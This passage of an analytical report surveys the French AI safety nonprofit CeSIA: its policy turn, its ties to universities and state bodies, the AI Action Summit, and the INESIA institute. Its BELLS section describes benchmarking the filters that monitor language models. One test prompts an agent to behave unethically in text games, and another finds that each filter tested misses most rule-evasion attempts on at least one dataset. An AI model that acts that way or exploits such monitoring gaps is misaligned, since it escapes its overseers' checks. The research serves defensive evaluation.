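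In a job notice of May 2026, CeSIA gave itself 18 months to build the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones. It wanted evaluations that do not depend on AI companies' goodwill, and disclosure required by law. It compared AI with banking before the 2008 crash, when banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed, and supervisors in a voluntary programme could inspect the books but not compel changes. It also cited an OpinionWay poll it had commissioned, in which 8% of French people wanted to accelerate AI development and 42% wanted to pause it or slow it significantly. CeSIA called the gap between public opinion and official policy "underexploited".

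The newsletter had a similar emphasis. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* argued that the AI Act would be useless if nobody enforced it, doubted that the European Commission was keen to stand up to Washington, and pointed to France's presidency of the G7 as an opportunity. An undated profile on the French job board makesense, *Centre pour la Sécurité de l'Ia*, gives CeSIA's mission as informing decision-makers, raising public awareness and studying public policy, and does not mention teaching.

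But CeSIA kept up some of its other work. Segerie still teaches the Turing Seminar and directs the AI Safety Atlas, and he is an official evaluator of manipulation risks for the EU's AI Office until 2028. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, another issue of CeSIA's newsletter, introduces the centre as a nonprofit for training, research and information. CeSIA also continued its public outreach. In a separate application on Manifund, it sought money to advise more video creators. It had already spent about 20 hours helping the French YouTuber Ego with a video that got more than four million views, and about ten hours on another video that got 25,000.

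Nanda's doubt therefore looks at least partly justified, and Berthet had already conceded this. It is less clear whether CeSIA concentrated on policy because it had found this work the most effective, as Berthet hoped to discover, or because a small team could not keep up everything else. In December 2024 CeSIA promised articles on how it evaluated its projects quantitatively, and those would be the natural place to look for an answer.

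CeSIA had also narrowed its subject and expanded its work beyond France. In 2024, Berthet aimed to influence France. In 2026, a team of seven was working on French policy, European law and a global agreement, and was recruiting for three positions that did not require French.

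## CeSIA's place among French universities, public bodies and AI safety groups

When CeSIA began work, the French government had mostly been hearing from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, had created a committee to advise on generative AI. According to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, an online post from mid-2024, the committee's members included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, a founder of Mistral, both well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk. Another member, the former digital minister Cédric O, had invested in Mistral and worked to loosen the AI Act's rules on general-purpose systems.

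The post's author had spent a year and a half in French AI safety circles and was working with the government on AI governance. Commenters call the author Lucie, and CeSIA listed a Lucie Philippon among its collaborators, so the author was probably close to CeSIA.

The committee published 25 recommendations in March 2024. It thought fears about AI were overblown, like earlier fears about electricity and trains, and that the greater danger was falling behind the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that the committee had called existential risks hypothetical.

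The committee also strongly supported open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. It argued that models capable of producing disinformation were already public, and that current models did not increase biological risks. CeSIA was more worried about future models, which people might misuse in many places at once or which might copy themselves without permission. Because the two positions partly concerned different models, the committee could have been right about every model available in early 2024 without addressing the risks of later ones, which nobody could recall after release.

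French officials also had reason to be wary of new rules for generative AI, because they had just helped to build the industry. At the start of 2023, LightOn was the only company in France building its own generative models, according to ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024), an account of the national AI strategy. The strategy's managers moved money into generative AI, and by late 2024 they counted more than a dozen such companies.

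According to the mid-2024 post, the government was still open to persuasion because "barely anybody" had presented the case for AI safety. The French AI safety community had about 20 people, and the post described CeSIA as the only organisation in it with a strong focus on reducing AI risk. The post's view of the government implied that a few well-informed people could make a difference. This was probably too optimistic, since LeCun, at least, knew the arguments and had rejected them.

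### Universities

CeSIA was in a better position at the universities, where it inherited the Turing Seminar, which carried credits at the ENS. But AI safety still had less academic standing than AI ethics. To change this, Dana and colleagues had wanted to meet established researchers and help them adapt their work to safety problems, which would be quicker than waiting for students to become professors.

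CeSIA had a place in the ENS timetable, but the school's leaders did not necessarily share its views. Anne Bouverot, who chaired the ENS board, was also co-chair of the government's AI committee and the main organiser of the AI Action Summit. *Introduction to French AI Policy* describes her as mainly concerned about bias, discrimination and the concentration of power.

CeSIA was also linked to Sorbonne University through its scientific director, Vincent Corruble. On CeSIA's first research paper, Corruble listed only his Sorbonne affiliation, while the lead author, Diego Dorn, listed both CeSIA and the Swiss university EPFL.

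On 11 February 2025, during the summit, CeSIA and Sorbonne University held a two-hour event on how national AI safety institutes could help governments base policy on evidence. Sorbonne University's notice, *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025), describes it as "an initiative of CeSIA" and an official side event of the summit. The notice listed speakers from the British institute and, subject to change, from its new French counterpart and the EU's AI Office. This is one of the few cases in which a French institution has itself described its work with CeSIA. CeSIA later organised an event on international AI coordination with Sciences Po, and the programme listed Segerie as introducing remarks by Yoshua Bengio.

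A course and a few events commit a university to very little. Permanent research posts in AI safety, which EffiSciences had hoped for in 2023, would have been a much stronger sign of acceptance. CeSIA reported none in its account of 2024.

### BELLS

CeSIA's main research project in 2024 was a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the filters that companies place around language models. Such a filter is a separate program that checks what users send to a model and what the model produces, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Many researchers were testing the models themselves, but few were testing the filters. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, proposed to do this in three ways:

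- with failures that researchers already understood well
- with recently discovered failures, to find out whether a filter could catch problems its makers had not planned for
- with newer kinds of system, such as AI agents that carry out a long series of actions, for which no suitable filters existed

The paper included one finished test of the third kind. It used Machiavelli, a collection of 134 text adventure games with more than 570,000 scenes, each annotated for harms such as lying or physical injury. Dorn and colleagues had a language model play the games 200 times. They told it to behave ethically in half the runs and to do as many unethical things as possible in the other half. They then removed these instructions from the records and tried to detect which instruction each run had received.

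Dorn and colleagues' simple detector scored 0.97 after 80 steps of a game, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. The task was fairly easy because the two sets of instructions were opposites and the detector had a lot of behaviour to analyse. They treated it as a baseline and were more interested in what made agents hard to supervise. An agent might make a promise at step 3 and forget it by step 30, so a filter checking one step at a time would detect nothing wrong. In some scenes every available choice was harmful, and judging the agent fairly required knowing what else it could have done.

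In December 2024 CeSIA reported the results of its comparison of existing filters. Every filter tested had at least one dataset on which it detected fewer than 34.2% of the attempts to get around a model's rules. This is good evidence against relying on any one filter for everything, but weaker evidence that the filters were bad overall, since a filter could fail on one dataset and do well on the rest. The more datasets a benchmark has, the more likely it is that every filter will fail on at least one.

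BELLS lasted longer than many of the projects CeSIA started that year. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presented a version that accounted for both how harmful a request was and how sophisticated its disguise was. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia) extended the work to 28 systems from 17 providers and added cost and speed, which matter to anyone choosing a filter.

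The founders also valued BELLS because it gave public bodies a reason to talk to them. Companies that sell filters have an interest in flattering results, and Dorn and colleagues argued that outsiders should do the testing. A nonprofit with no filter to sell could do that, even if it was small and new. Variengien's OECD profile describes the project as a bridge between technical research and governance for the same reason.

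It also suited the way CeSIA presented AI risk. The team preferred to discuss demonstrated failures with outsiders and avoided theoretical topics such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This was sensible with an audience that considered the worst risks hypothetical. But a filter that misses two-thirds of the misuse in one dataset is a flaw in a current product, and a civil servant could take it seriously without worrying any more about losing control of AI.

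CeSIA noted that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, had included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Inclusion made the benchmark easier to find, but the entry, OECD's *BELLS*, carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools. The entry also lists no examples of anyone using BELLS.

### Round tables and the AI Action Summit

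In mid-2024 Berthet said that CeSIA had not yet started advocacy work. By December CeSIA reported holding a series of round tables called the Turing Dialogues. Participants included three French public bodies: the data protection authority (CNIL), the cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE). The OECD, Mistral, Mozilla and the Canadian research institute Mila also took part. CeSIA said that it had presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations, and it planned more round tables for January and February 2025 as an official side event of the summit.

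CeSIA was also working with the OECD on how to set numerical risk thresholds and helping to draft the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. This was a lot for an organisation that had been operating for about seven months. Most of it, though, was access to institutions. CeSIA named no decision that any of the French bodies had made differently as a result, though it would have been early to expect one.

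The closest thing to a measure of CeSIA's influence is its own statement that the final report of the summit's expert consultation cited its contribution 11 times. *AI and Democracy*, a page by the participation platform Make.org, confirms that the consultation took place, from 18 September to 15 November 2024, with a summary due to reach the summit's organisers in December. *Citizens and Experts Unite*, by The Future Society, the think tank that led the expert part, reports contributions from more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts. One of the five priorities in its summary was shared safety standards with "clear thresholds for oversight", a subject CeSIA was working on.

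The summary does not name contributors, so CeSIA is the only source for the 11 citations. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the report cited others. Some 200 experts took part, so 11 could be a large share or an ordinary one.

The AI Action Summit went badly for groups like CeSIA. France had dropped "safety" from the title Britain used in 2023, and *Introduction to French AI Policy* had raised the concern in mid-2024 that safety would lose its place on the agenda as well. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes lively side events, some about loss of human control, that seemed to form "an entirely separate" summit from the one industry and investors attended. Many civil society organisations were extremely disappointed by the final declaration.

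CeSIA's events were part of the side programme, where they competed with many others. About a hundred events connected with the summit were due to take place on 11 February alone, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Official status put CeSIA on the programme but gave it no place in the governments' negotiations over the declaration.

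### The LNE and the national institute

CeSIA made its strongest claim about its standing with the state in December 2024, when it wrote that it had "close links" with the LNE and that the laboratory was "going to set up" France's national organisation for evaluating AI. It also said it was advising the government on creating this body, the closest French equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere.

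The LNE was a useful contact. It had worked on testing AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations, according to LNE (2025). But plans for a national body predated CeSIA's relationship with the LNE. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024) called for a French AI authority in January 2024. That May, the month CeSIA probably began operating, the government announced an evaluation centre, which it intended Inria and the LNE to run together.

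On 31 January 2025 the government inaugurated the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Its four members are all public bodies: ANSSI, Inria, the LNE and PEReN, a state unit with expertise in regulating digital platforms. Two government departments lead it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. The state created no new legal structure for INESIA, so it is closer to a standing arrangement between existing bodies than to a new agency.

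CeSIA had therefore been right that the LNE would take part in the institute, but had overestimated its role. The LNE became one of four members under two outside departments, so good relations with it gave CeSIA at most a contact inside INESIA. By December 2024 it should also have been clear that Inria would be involved.

It is unknown whether CeSIA's advice affected the result. LNE did not mention CeSIA when it described the new institute, but a public laboratory would not normally thank a nonprofit in such a notice. The best sign of a working relationship is that the organisers of the Sorbonne event, held 11 days after the inauguration, hoped to have an INESIA speaker.

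The state has since put much more money into the field than CeSIA could hope to raise. In October 2026, LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a news item from a French scientific information service, reported that Inria was launching a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. That is roughly 40 times the $338,000 CeSIA budgeted for its first year, though Inria will presumably spend it over several years. CeSIA cannot produce as much research, but it can still test products that public bodies have not yet tested, or criticise the government in public, which INESIA's members are badly placed to do.

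### SaferAI and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab

Two co-founders of EffiSciences went on to other organisations with similar concerns. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, and Jérémy Andréoletti heads research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. These groups are easy to confuse with CeSIA, particularly since Campos was also one of CeSIA's first advisers.

SaferAI specialises in risk management, the methods that industries such as aviation use to identify dangers and keep them within agreed limits. It rates how well the leading AI companies manage risk. Campos has also worked on technical standards at the international and European standards bodies. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI advised governments, safety institutes and companies, and had helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, to write its risk management framework. SaferAI's main audience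 is people who already have to manage AI risks, while CeSIA has put far more effort into reaching students, journalists and the general public. BELLS also differs from SaferAI's ratings in that it tests products rather than companies.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab is closer to what CeSIA has become. Tom David is its co-founder and chief executive. The makesense page *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab* lists it as a nonprofit in Puteaux, just outside Paris, specialising in security and international coordination. According to David's profile at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the lab studies loss of control, how to verify what advanced models can do, and what might lead countries to cooperate. David also co-founded PRISM Eval, which evaluates the safety of AI models, and belongs to the EU's scientific panel on AI.

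This overlaps with CeSIA's work on international red lines, and the overlap began before the Paris summit, when David appealed for money on Manifund in *Hiring AI policy collaborators to prepare France AI Action Summit*. He was missing opportunities for lack of time and wanted a small team to answer requests from decision-makers and write articles and technical notes. CeSIA was also asking donors on Manifund to fund policy work in France, and neither appeal explains why the two were separate. The clearest difference is that CeSIA also teaches and campaigns publicly, while the lab concentrates on research and analysis for officials.

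### Ethicists, sceptics and critics

In its 2024 appeal on Manifund, CeSIA listed polarisation among the ways it could fail. It described AI ethics and AI safety as "somewhat divided" and saw "sparks" of the same conflict in France. To counter this, it had started inviting people from different fields, with different beliefs, to the same panels and round tables, and planned to continue.

Joint panels can help prevent quarrels between people who have not yet met, but they do less to resolve disagreement over which risks deserve attention first. The participants CeSIA named in December 2024 suggest that it had more success bringing together regulators and companies than ethicists. They included the CNIL and Mozilla, which both work on present-day harms, but no French university group in AI ethics. The speakers at a separate symposium it helped organise were Bengio, Stuart Russell and the EU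 policy specialist Dan Nechita. CeSIA reported unanimous interest in red lines, which is less surprising because Bengio had already supported its opinion piece calling for them.

Published French criticism of CeSIA by name is hard to find. Its opponents mostly rejected the idea of catastrophic risk, as the government's committee did, without discussing CeSIA itself. *Introduction to French AI Policy* criticized the committee for treating AI's current abilities as fixed and not considering what future models might do. In a comment on that post, a member of PauseAI France, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, said that the group was writing a rebuttal of the committee's report. It is unclear whether CeSIA backed the rebuttal. CeSIA's December 2024 list of activities includes even single blog posts but no rebuttal, so it probably had no leading role, though it could have signed or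 helped informally.

The Carnegie Endowment set out a more specifically French objection when it discussed France's plans for the summit. France could argue that the United States and Britain had turned AI into a security issue, and that other countries might accept strict rules in exchange for access to the technology, leaving its development to a few countries. Carnegie also warned that France would have to show it was not simply protecting its own AI companies, and that denying the risks would not be enough.

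CeSIA was open to this objection because its main named funders were foreign and its ideas had come largely from the English-speaking world. A French critic could have portrayed it as a channel for foreign priorities, though there is no sign that anyone prominent did so in 2024. CeSIA's proposals gave it a partial defence. It wanted public authorities to set binding limits for all developers, including the American companies, which would give the French state more control over foreign AI than it had under voluntary commitments. But the limits would also bind Mistral, so this defence was unlikely to persuade people whose first aim was to help a French company catch up.
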